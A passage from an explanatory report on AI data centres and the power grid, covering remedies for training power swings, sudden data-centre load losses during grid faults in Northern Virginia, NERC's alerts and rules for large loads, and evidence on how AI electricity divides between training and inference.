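Defenders of training can reply that engineers have already solved much of the problem of these swings. The quickest remedy is to run extra work on the chips when they would otherwise be idle. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that starts extra matrix multiplications when a chip's activity drops and cuts back when training resumes. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it used a considerable amount of processor time to monitor power every millisecond, and a fault in the extra work could crash the training job.

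Meta has since reported a clearer success. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. Meta's filler program runs all the time and measures how quickly its own instructions finish. If they slow down, the training job probably needs the same part of the chip, and the filler gives way. On a region-scale training cluster, it removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. That figure excludes the filler's electricity use, which can reach nearly 800 W per chip. According to Malik, critics object to using power for dummy calculations when supply is already tight.

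The GB200 can also limit its own power swings. An operator sets how fast its power may rise or fall, a minimum level while a job is running, and how long the chip must hold that level after work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their real training trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. For a job that would otherwise average 100 MW for 90 days, that is an extra 23 GWh, more than 17 times the estimated energy for training GPT-3.

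Even then, a swing of about 20% remains, because the minimum cannot be set above 90% and the chips can briefly exceed their rated power by at least 10%. On the 1 GW site, that would cut the swing from 750 MW to about 200 MW, still far above Southern Company's limit. The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks only one to two years, depending on use. Oracle was presenting its own filler software as the alternative, and neither source gives data on failures after long use.

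Batteries avoid most of the waste by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put them in the racks, where they protect the site's own equipment as well as the grid, but rate this as the most expensive of the remedies they compare. Jensen and colleagues built a version that needs no changes to the training software. Capacitors and inductors absorb changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles the slower ones. When the load fell by 80%, the power drawn from the grid declined gradually over more than 30 seconds. Their prototype handles 10 kW, but a modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kW.

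Batteries can smooth a sudden drop in load, but the difficulty is power more than energy. To spread a 750 MW drop evenly over 40 seconds, they would have to absorb an average of 375 MW, or about 4.2 MWh in total. Newkirk and colleagues model standard battery packs that store 240 MWh and deliver 60 MW. One pack could store more than fifty times the energy required, but the site would need 13 packs to absorb 750 MW at once.

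A site that already has large batteries may be able to smooth its power demand at almost no extra cost. In the off-grid solar designs that Newkirk and colleagues studied, moving some of the batteries close to the servers changed the cost of energy by 1% or less. However, they assumed, but did not test, that these batteries would keep the power steady during training. The cost would also rise sharply if the batteries wore out within months, as some of Bloomberg's sources described.

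Companies could instead time their jobs so that the swings cancel. In a simulation by Krajacic and colleagues, two nearby sites working in step nearly doubled the voltage oscillation, while a delay of half a cycle (0.875 seconds) cut it to about 3% of what one site caused alone. This looks hard to sustain in practice, because the two jobs would have to hold that delay for weeks. If the length of an iteration typically varies by about 10%, as Ko and Zhu assume, the jobs would drift out of alignment within a few cycles unless something kept correcting them.

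Smoothing each site's load looks more dependable. Ko and Zhu found that reducing the fluctuation at its source steadied the grid much more than adding damping to generators. Combining the methods should work better still. Choukse and colleagues recommend rack batteries for the regular swings, and chip limits and filler work for the start and end of a job. Those limits would also help when a grid operator orders a pause, because stopping a job instantly would cause the sudden drop in load that smoothing is meant to prevent.

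Fast swings therefore make training the harder load mainly where developers have not paid to remove them. Several of Malik's sources said this was common because companies rushing to add computing capacity were installing too little smoothing equipment. A utility can require such equipment before connecting a site, as Southern Company's limits effectively do, but it has no comparable way to delay live inference requests.

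Smoothing also doesn't reduce how much power a site needs. Bashir and colleagues point out that a 10 GW campus still draws 10 GW however steady its load becomes, which is about 12% of peak demand in Texas and 39% in New England. An inference campus of that size would need just as much.

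## The case that the site matters more than the kind of work

Most clusters run both training and inference on the same chips, as Nowicka notes, so comparing the two is less useful than it would be if each data centre did only one. The largest sudden losses of data centre load also began with backup power equipment, which reacts to the grid's voltage whatever the computers are doing. On this third view, a utility learns more from how a site schedules its jobs and protects its equipment than from whether it trains models or serves them.

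### When both kinds of work share the chips

Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated a data centre that mixes the two. They used power records for 98,000 batch jobs from a computing centre at MIT. For inference, they used a week of logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud, covering 44 million requests for conversation or help with code. The logs contain no power readings, so they added separate power measurements of H100 chips serving seven representative models.

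In the simulation, inference has first claim on the chips. Batch jobs use whatever capacity remains and wait in a queue when there isn't enough. The researchers kept the number of chips and the total amount of work fixed, and changed only the mix:

inference share = inference work ÷ (inference work + batch work)

They then measured variability and ramps. Variability is the standard deviation of the site's power divided by its average power, so it shows how far demand departs from that average over the whole period. The ramp is the change in power over 15 minutes, also divided by the average.

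Suppose two sites both average 80 MW. One climbs steadily from 70 to 90 MW over twelve hours and falls back over the next twelve. The other jumps between 77 and 83 MW every quarter-hour. The first has nearly twice the variability (7.2% against 3.8%), but its power changes by only 0.4 MW each quarter-hour, compared with 6 MW at the second.

In the simulation, variability was lowest when the site ran a mix of batch jobs and inference, and higher when it ran only one of them. At busy sites, the typical ramp grew as inference took a larger share of the work, then levelled off or shrank when inference dominated. A mixed site's power draw can therefore be smoother overall than that of a site doing only one kind of work, but still be harder for the grid to follow from one quarter-hour to the next.

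Queues explain most of the difference. When Majumder and colleagues simulated batch work alone, a burst of new jobs had little effect on how many were running, because the new jobs joined the queue. When they simulated inference alone, a burst of requests raised power within the same 15 minutes, because users won't wait. At a site that runs both, queued jobs use the capacity that inference leaves idle. Inference tends to rise from midday into the evening while batch work falls, so the total varies less over the day than either part.

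The ramps remain, however, because filling a gap takes time. Suppose inference on a 1,000-chip site drops from 600 chips to 500 within a quarter-hour, and queued jobs can take over 60 of the freed chips at once. The site still loses the load of 40 chips in that quarter-hour. Other jobs may fill those 40 over the next hour, so the dip hardly affects the day's variability, but the grid has already had to adjust to it.

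The ramps stop growing at high inference shares partly because a busy site has no idle chips left, so another burst of requests cannot raise power much further. Batch jobs also add less to the ramps as they make up less of the work.

The site's operator can influence the ramps without changing the mix of work. Batch jobs that save checkpoints often can pause and resume as capacity changes, so they fill gaps more quickly. With longer intervals between checkpoints, the simulated ramps were larger and the smoothest mix contained less inference. The U was also deeper at high utilisation.

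These results only partly support the view that the site matters more than the kind of work. They show that a utility cannot predict a mixed site's behaviour by averaging a training site and an inference site. But the explanation still depends on whether work can wait, and under that explanation inference is the main source of ramps over 15 minutes. This supports the view that inference is the harder load, at least on this timescale.

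The simulation leaves out cooling, on-site batteries and backup generators, any of which could change the load before it reaches the grid. Majumder and colleagues scaled all power to each scenario's average, so their results compare one mix with another and do not predict a real site's demand in megawatts. They also had to multiply the MIT power records, which came from the older V100 chip, by a constant to match the level of an H100. That assumes the newer chip's power rises and falls in the same pattern.

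The largest gap is in the training jobs. A university cluster runs many separate jobs that can use spare capacity, whereas a frontier training run may occupy a whole site for weeks, with no other jobs queued to use idle capacity. The simulation also averages each job's power over a minute, which hides the synchronised swings that make large training runs difficult. It is probably a better guide to AI companies' experiments and smaller jobs than to their final runs.

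### Why data centres leave the grid after a fault

The stronger evidence for the third view comes from sites that stopped drawing power from the grid without warning. These events start with a fault, such as a short circuit on a power line. The voltage drops sharply across the surrounding area until automatic switches cut off the line, which they do within a few hundredths of a second. The switches then reconnect the line to test whether the fault has gone, as it often has after a lightning strike. If it hasn't, each attempt causes another voltage drop.

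A customer with good ride-through stays connected during these dips. Data centres often disconnect, because even a brief dip can shut down servers and the equipment that cools them. They protect themselves with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over as soon as the voltage falls and can power the site until its generators start. This is what the UPS is meant to do, but the effect on the grid is the same as if a large customer had suddenly switched off.

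NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first event of its size involving data centres, in which about 1,500 MW of load left the grid. All of it came from data centres, which Mughees and colleagues place in Northern Virginia. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. The fault was permanent, but the switches at both ends of the line kept reconnecting it, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and pulled the local voltage down to 25–40% of normal.

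The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of that load. NERC talked to the owners and found that their backup systems had behaved in several ways:

| Backup arrangement | Reaction to a brief dip | Return to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Battery UPS, central or in the racks | Batteries take over at once | Automatic, soon after the voltage recovers |
| Rotary UPS, with a flywheel and a diesel engine | The flywheel takes over and the engine starts | Usually by hand |
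| A control that counts dips, added to a battery UPS | After typically three dips in a minute, the whole site moves to backup | By hand |

The counting control caused most of the loss. It is meant to disconnect a site from a supply that looks unreliable, but repeated attempts to reconnect the line triggered it. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load, or 84% of the total loss, dropped off and stayed off for hours. Each system worked as its owner intended. Neither the switches nor the UPS controls depended on what the servers were computing.

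### The larger loss of July 2026

A similar but larger event happened two years later, at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Dominion attributed this to overheating caused by badly tightened bolts. The protection equipment again worked correctly, cutting off each fault within two to three cycles of the current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

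According to the timeline Dominion gave PJM, the region's grid operator, the line first opened at 7:56:09, and three attempts to reconnect it had failed by 7:56:30. Three seconds later, 2,970 MW of data centre load left the grid. The pattern resembles the one that counting controls produced in 2024, although Wharton's presentation for PJM, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), attributes the loss only to the data centres' likely ride-through performance.

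A second wave of 1,099 MW followed about a minute later, and according to PJM, the first wave caused it. When a large load disconnects, voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. The higher voltage then led more data centres to switch to their own supply. Data centres therefore need to ride through high voltage as well as dips, or one group disconnecting can cause another to do the same.

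The best available figure for the lost load is about 3,800 MW, though accounts differ. Mughees and colleagues give both 3 GW and 3.8 GW, and early reports used the lower figure. Owens, founder of the energy data company AIxEnergy.io, cites PJM as first reporting a loss of more than 3 GW. PJM later put the loss at about 3,800 MW and called the event the largest of its kind on its system. Load across PJM's grid fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, while Dominion estimates a fall of 3,869 MW in its own zone. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than either total, and Dominion describes its findings as preliminary.

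That is about five times the 750 MW swing of the earlier hypothetical training site, but it happened once rather than every few seconds. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz, just inside the normal upper limit. PJM's area control error swung from a shortage of 246 MW to a surplus of 3,928 MW within about a minute. Operators told power plants to produce less and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC's rules allow 30. PJM says the event did not significantly affect the grid's reliability.

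The load returned within 30 minutes, which could have caused a second problem. If 3,800 MW returns evenly over half an hour, demand rises by about 127 MW a minute. At the ramp rates Jensen and colleagues give, it would take six to thirteen fast gas turbines to match that increase. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warns that uncontrolled reconnection could cause problems in future and advises grid companies to agree ramp rates with large customers.

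### Whether the computing made any difference

Neither NERC's review nor the PJM and Dominion presentations separate the lost load into training, inference and other computing. Much of it was probably other computing. The data centres that switched away in 2026 were in Loudoun and Prince William counties, which Dominion says handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. Even if that figure is too high, the counties clearly host a lot of ordinary web and cloud computing.

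Cryptocurrency mining offers a clearer test because it involves neither training nor inference. NERC (2026) published a separate review of mining sites that cut their load during faults which the grid had cleared normally. Mughees and colleagues count 26 such events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025, each involving more than 100 MW. The sites shed between 17% and 95% of their load. Oil and gas sites accounted for a substantial part of another loss of more than 1,500 MW in Texas in December 2022.

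Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, calls the data centres "too sensitive" to voltage and thinks they are disconnecting too early. He compares them to wind and solar farms, where the settings on power converters once caused disconnections during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for the farms in 2019. The comparison suggests that better settings could prevent many of the data centres' disconnections without any change to the computing.

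The kind of work could still matter indirectly. A company serving users loses business as soon as its servers stop, so it has a reason to choose cautious settings. A company training a model can resume from a checkpoint, although one failed server may halt thousands of others. NERC attributes the differences it found to equipment and owners' settings, and does not compare training sites with inference sites. The evidence shows that these disconnections can happen without AI work of either kind, but it doesn't show that training and inference carry the same risk.

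A site's place on the grid also matters. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1 GW data centre with a central UPS and changed only the strength of the grid at its connection point. They measured this strength as short-circuit capacity, which is roughly how steady the grid's voltage stays when something disturbs it. When they cut that capacity from 6 to 2 gigavolt-amperes, the time constant of a small voltage disturbance, which is the time it takes to shrink by about 63%, rose from 18 to 40 milliseconds.

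The simulated site remained stable in every case that met its operating limits, so the result does not set a maximum safe size, but it does show that the same equipment can respond differently in two places. Mughees and colleagues therefore argue that a region with plenty of electricity may still have no suitable connection point for a large campus. Equipment also matters, even among neighbouring campuses. Dominion traced the oscillation of nearly 15 Hz described earlier to a single campus, although the affected substations served several.

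### NERC's alerts and the problem with load models

Grid planners need to know about this behaviour before they connect a site. They use a load model, a set of equations that predicts how a customer's demand will change with voltage or frequency. If they assume a data centre will stay connected, the model can predict a harmless dip when the real grid would lose 1,500 MW of demand. NERC has warned that large, fast-changing loads are "not accurately portrayed in current models," according to the American Public Power Association.

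NERC first tried asking for improvements. It issued *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (September 2025) after several unexpected losses of at least 1,000 MW. This was a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions and requires companies to respond. Dharmawardena (2026) summarises the responses in *Large Loads Action Plan*, a presentation for NERC. Many grid companies had no specific procedures for large loads, and many had no process for coordinating the settings that make equipment disconnect. Many were also waiting for another organisation, usually their regional grid operator, to act.

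Basic information about large loads is also lacking. Felter, in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, an article for a regional reliability organisation, lists inadequate modelling and few recordings of how these loads behave during disturbances. Grid companies often have no direct contact with the people who run the sites, so it is hard to get the data for a better model. Existing planning assumptions come mostly from experience with traditional industry.

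In May 2026 NERC moved to Level 3, its highest level of alert. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) says this was only the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), says the earlier responses showed that companies generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with the risks, and it sets out seven "essential actions." Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert does not legally oblige them to take the actions, and NERC cannot penalise them if they don't.

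For modelling, NERC asks planners to use at least PERC1 (Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing), which can represent a load that stops drawing power during a disturbance and resumes later. Planners should model the computers separately from the cooling equipment, whose motors react differently. They should also collect the site's UPS settings, the voltage at which the site disconnects from the grid, and the conditions under which it reconnects.

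These requests are better suited to the disconnections than to synchronised training. Planners must ask for a site's maximum ramp in megawatts per minute, which could miss a swing lasting only a second, although NERC lets them require more detailed models. Even with better data, a model may not be reliable, given the poor record of site models in Cheerla and Yogarathnam's review. Another of the seven actions is for grid companies to install recorders that capture how sites behave during faults. This may help, because modellers could test their predictions against the recordings.

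NERC evidently expects the kind of work to affect how a site behaves, even though sites used for training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary data processing can all disconnect in the same way. In the alert, it asks planners to find out how much of a site's computing goes to each kind of work, and says each may need its own model data. It also wants a new review when an owner converts a site to a significantly different use, such as turning a cryptocurrency mine into a training centre.

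### Rules that depend on size and connection

The binding rules now being developed depend less on the type of computing. NERC's draft definition of a computational load site covers AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining and other data centre work. Whether a site's owner must register depends on the site's size and connection voltage. The first draft set the threshold at 20 MW and 60 kV. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that it had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV by October 2026, when NERC's first standards for these loads passed their final ballot.

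The first standards will not stop another event like that of July 2026, because they deal mainly with connection requirements and modelling data. PJM expects NERC to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. While preparing its own rules, PJM (2026) proposed in September that large computational loads should stay connected through disturbances that the grid clears normally, and said it would work with existing sites on a plan for changing their settings. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals in November to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US transmission grid.

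Even a rule that ignores the kind of work may affect training and inference differently. Serving sites of 10–30 MW, the range Bashir and colleagues consider typical, would fall below NERC's 50 MW threshold, while a large training campus would be well above it. Yet small sites can cause a large loss of load if they disconnect together. According to Mughees and colleagues, the 1,500 MW that left the grid in 2024 was spread over about 60 load points, an average of 25 MW each. Some of those points may belong to the same site, which NERC would count as one, but the threshold could still exclude part of the load that a single fault can remove.

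## How AI's electricity divides between training and inference

NERC wants planners to know each site's mix of training and inference, but nobody has published a measured split for the AI industry as a whole. The split matters mainly for two of the three difficulties described at the start. If inference is becoming the dominant use, more of AI's load can't wait when power is short, and demand in 2031 will depend more on how people use AI than on how many models companies train. The split matters much less for swings within seconds, which depend on how many chips a single job keeps synchronized.

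### Three conflicting statements

In April 2026, Spencer and Singh wrote that AI's energy use had already "shifted decisively from training to inference." A month later, Bashir and colleagues wrote that inference accounted for less than half of AI computing's energy use. Ko and Zhu had earlier attributed most of the power used at AI-centred data centres to training and fine-tuning.

Spencer and Singh give no figure or source for the shift. They say inference is growing because AI has more users and because reasoning models and agents do more computing for each task. But training has been growing too, so these reasons don't establish which uses more electricity.

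A calculation in the same chapter gives reason to doubt the claim as stated. If people sent 10 billion requests a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, and each used 1 Wh, which is a high estimate, the total would be about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. Spencer and Singh conclude that most of the capacity AI companies plan must be for other uses, such as training, video and image generation, agents or business software. They add that none of the companies that publish energy figures per request has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

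The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple from 2025 to about 465 TWh in 2030, which puts the 2025 total at around 150 TWh. For 1 Wh requests to account for half of the 2025 total, people would have to send about 200 billion a day. If inference does use most of this electricity, most of it must be heavier work than ordinary chat, or work that no person requested directly.

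Bashir and colleagues state that inference uses a minority of AI's electricity, but they cite no source. They expect inference to overtake training because it earns the money that companies spend on training, so it has to grow faster than training if profit margins are to hold. They also write that industry disclosures already show a substantial and growing share for inference, but for this they cite a 2024 paper that measured the energy of individual AI tasks.

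Ko and Zhu base their argument on how training and inference run, not on measurements of how much electricity each uses, and it depends on their assumption that inference is small and intermittent. They also cite a forecast that a single training run could draw 4–16 GW by 2030, compared with 1.9 GW for OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025. Their statement covers only AI-centred sites, and they assume that inference mostly runs elsewhere, on lower-power equipment. It could therefore be true of those sites and still be weak evidence about the industry's total.

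### Figures from before ChatGPT

Inference had a larger share than training at Google and Meta before chatbots became popular. Google researchers reported in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that inference used about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Meta's researchers reported the same year that 70% of the power capacity of the company's AI equipment went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments.

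Google and Meta were running models for products such as search, advertising and recommendations, which billions of people used every day. Most of these models took far less computing to train than today's largest language models. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how a company like OpenAI divides its electricity between training and inference in 2026, though they may still describe the parts of Google and Meta that do the same work as before.

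The often repeated claim that inference makes up 80–90% of AI computing dates to at least 2019. NVIDIA gave that range for machine-learning workloads, and Amazon's cloud business gave a similar figure. Both were selling chips for inference at the time. They were estimating workload or demand rather than measuring electricity, and their figures predate the enormous growth in training.

### What AI companies spend on each

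More recent evidence comes from the companies' computing bills. OpenAI rented almost all its computing in 2024, so its bills cover almost everything it used. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, which was only part of the research cost because OpenAI spread it over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings 2024 spending to $2 billion for research and $5 billion for total research and development (R&D). The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

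Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly even. Spending figures are consistent with that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives projected R&D computing costs of about $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that all of OpenAI's cloud computing that year cost $16 billion, which leaves about $7 billion for everything other than R&D.

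Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026), a blog post repeating Epoch AI's estimates, puts the company's total spending on computing at $6.8 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion for running its models.

| | Training and other R&D | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
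| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

Smaller developers can be much further from an even split. The Chinese company Z.ai spent 58% of its budget on R&D computing in the first half of 2025. Z.ai and the two other companies in Epoch AI's comparison each spent at most 70% of their budgets on computing of all kinds, so inference made up at most about 17% of Z.ai's computing costs.

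If the OpenAI figures are right, spending on inference nearly quadrupled in a year, while spending on R&D rose by about 80%. Demand from training grew too, so the utilities supplying OpenAI's data centres had to serve more of both. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Splitting the first figure by 2024 spending shares and the second evenly gives a rough estimate that R&D grew from 0.44 to 0.95 GW and inference from 0.16 to 0.95 GW.

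These accounts also leave out some inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this work would raise the computing behind OpenAI's models by about 25%, or 50% at most. If OpenAI's own computing was split evenly between training and inference in 2025, counting Microsoft's work would bring inference to 60% of the total, or 67% at most. Whether inference exceeds half of a company's computing can therefore depend on whether analysts count its partners' work.

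Later company accounts are better documented but harder to divide between training and inference. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public share offering on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that amount for the first half of the year. The investor-research site Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone, and notes that this expense line includes spending beyond serving customers. The figures show how fast Anthropic's computing bill is growing, but not which kind of work is driving the increase.

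OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, but the payments don't show how much of the computing was used for training and how much for inference.

### Experiments and models that nobody releases

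The R&D column in the table covers much more than the training of finished models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of the final training runs for released models with their developers' total spending on R&D computing. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the total came from documents the companies published when they listed shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each model needed.

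Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest of OpenAI's R&D computing included generating artificial training data. The proportions are similar even though OpenAI spent over twenty times as much as either of the others. MiniMax's share is higher in large part because of one video generator, Hailuo 02, which probably accounted for about 40% of its final-run computing. Excluding the final runs of the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is a low estimate because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

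Final training runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's total computing spending in 2024, which included inference. Jobs that synchronize computers across a whole site may therefore account for only a small part of a developer's yearly electricity use.

Even if training uses a small share of AI's yearly electricity, it can be a large load in one place. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000–100,000 H100 chips for 90–165 days. Those chips would draw 37–91 MW before cooling, based on the average server power that Newkirk and colleagues measured, and their power draw would rise and fall together. A large experiment could cause the same swings, even if the company never released the resulting model.

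### Why spending is a poor guide to electricity

Denain and Wu stress that their percentages measure money rather than calculations. To get from one to the other, they first work out how long the chips must run:

chip-hours = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the job achieves. Multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour then gives the cost.

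A job of 10 septillion calculations, run at 25% utilisation on chips that can perform about 989 trillion a second, needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 each. At 10% utilisation, it needs 28 million chip-hours, which cost $56 million. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs because chips sit idle between attempts or while researchers look for the cause of a failure. R&D other than final runs therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

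Neither measure exactly matches the split in electricity, because a chip's power use depends on what it is doing. Suppose a company divides its chip-hours evenly between training and serving. Its training chips average 85% of their maximum power and its serving chips average 50%, which is close to the measurements described earlier for steady training and for writing answers. Training would then use 63% of the chips' electricity. Idle time during experiments would lower training's share.

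Prices also distort spending as a measure of electricity use, because a chip rented at short notice costs more per hour but uses no more electricity. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed most of the fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If a company rents such chips mainly to meet customer demand, inference will take a larger share of its spending than of its electricity use.

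These differences can easily move inference's share from just above half to just below it, or the reverse. Inference's 44% share at OpenAI in 2025 is measured in money. Its share of electricity could have been several points lower, since serving chips usually draw less power than training chips. The rise from 26% the year before is more informative, because Epoch AI measured both years in roughly the same way.

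### From one company to the whole industry

Even an exact figure for OpenAI would not cover most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, weighted by their computing power. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

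Google and Meta own much of the rest but use it for other work. About half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put the share of Meta's AI computing used by recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, at about half. Other companies run openly available language models or use AI for biology, robotics, sound and images.

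Suppose the five leading developers use 45% of the world's AI computing and divide it evenly between R&D and inference. Inference's share of the total would be about 36% if it takes a quarter of the remaining 55%, and about 64% if it takes three quarters. Bashir and colleagues would be right in the first case and Spencer and Singh in the second, even though OpenAI's use of computing is the same in both.

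The higher figure seems more likely for computing time. Recommendation systems and openly available models exist mainly to serve users, and inference had the larger share at Google and Meta when such work made up most of their AI computing. But customers who rent chips from a cloud company may be training models on them, and chips running inference draw less power than chips running training. Inference may well use more than half of AI's electricity by now, but the published evidence doesn't support the word "decisively."

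### Training that works like inference

Some computing is both training and inference, and the amount may be growing. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a developer has the model write several attempts at each problem, which is inference, and scores the results. Software then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely, and the process repeats. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, among others.

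Generating attempts during reinforcement learning is the same computation as answering a user, including the long decode phase, when chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" for this reason and assume that it achieves 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for earlier stages of training. Their appendix uses a lower range, 1–10%. Reinforcement learning can therefore take up a larger share of chip-hours than of calculations.

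Its effect on the grid probably combines features of training and inference. As with other training, no user is waiting, so a developer can pause or queue the job. But the attempts differ in length and finish at different times, which should make the chips' power use less synchronised while they are writing. Updating the model then synchronises their power use again. The size of the swings in the site's total power use would depend on how the developer arranges the two stages, since some chips can write new attempts while others update the model.

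Epoch AI assumed that the extra stage of training for OpenAI's first reasoning models used 1% to 30% as much computing as training the underlying model. It expects OpenAI to expand this stage as the company learns to do so productively.

The share of computing counted as inference can change considerably with how the work is classified. Suppose a company divides its computing evenly between R&D and serving users, and a fifth of the R&D consists of running models to generate artificial training data or attempts at training tasks. Sorting the work by purpose gives 50% inference, while sorting it by what the chips are doing gives 60%. The 50% figure would be more useful to a grid operator who needs the site to use less power on a hot evening, because no user is waiting for the extra 10%.

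## Measured energy per request, from text to video

Inference's electricity use depends on the number of requests and the energy each one takes. Published figures for a single request range from about 0.05 Wh for a short text answer to several hundred watt-hours for a few seconds of video. These figures are most useful for forecasting, because a utility planning for 2031 needs some idea of whether people will mostly ask AI for text or for video. They are little help in judging how fast a load swings or whether it can be postponed.

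A grid has to supply power, so the energy of a request matters only together with the rate at which requests arrive:

average power in watts = requests per second × watt-hours per request × 3,600

For example, a service that answers 1,000 requests a second at 0.24 Wh each draws about 0.86 MW on average.

### What a measurement includes

Two studies of the same task can report energy figures that differ several-fold because they count different equipment. Some count only the accelerators. Others add the rest of the server, and a few also include cooling, power-conversion losses and idle machines kept ready for surges in requests.

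Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, counted all of these for Google's Gemini assistant. They read the power at the supply units of the machines running Gemini, including the supporting models that rank and route requests. They then added the data centre's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 took 0.24 Wh, which builds up as follows:

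| What the count includes | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators while they are working | 0.14 Wh |
| Plus the servers' ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 Wh |
| Plus idle machines | 0.22 Wh |
| Plus cooling and power conversion | 0.24 Wh |

For comparison with laboratory tests, they also counted only the energy used by accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, which came to 0.10 Wh, less than half the full figure. Even the full figure excludes the networks between Google and its users, the users' own devices and model training.

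Independent researchers rarely have access to a company's data centres, so most measure the chips or a single server. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on NVIDIA's H100 chip and the newer B200, and measured only the chips' energy use. It puts the chips' share of a data centre's energy use at 50–70%, which would make the site's total 1.4 to 2 times its figures. Ostrovsky puts the share at less than half, which would make the total more than double.

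How busy the chips are can affect the result even more than what the study counts. Chung and colleagues found that processing more requests together could cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its original level. AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, runs one request at a time to compare models on equal terms, but a busy commercial service would not work that way. Elsworth and colleagues give an example in which two methods of measuring the same model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, produced results of about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, concludes that prominent estimates that ignore the conditions of large-scale services are 4 to 20 times too high.

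### Ordinary text prompts

Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt is the best-documented figure for a commercial chatbot, but it is an unusual kind of median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

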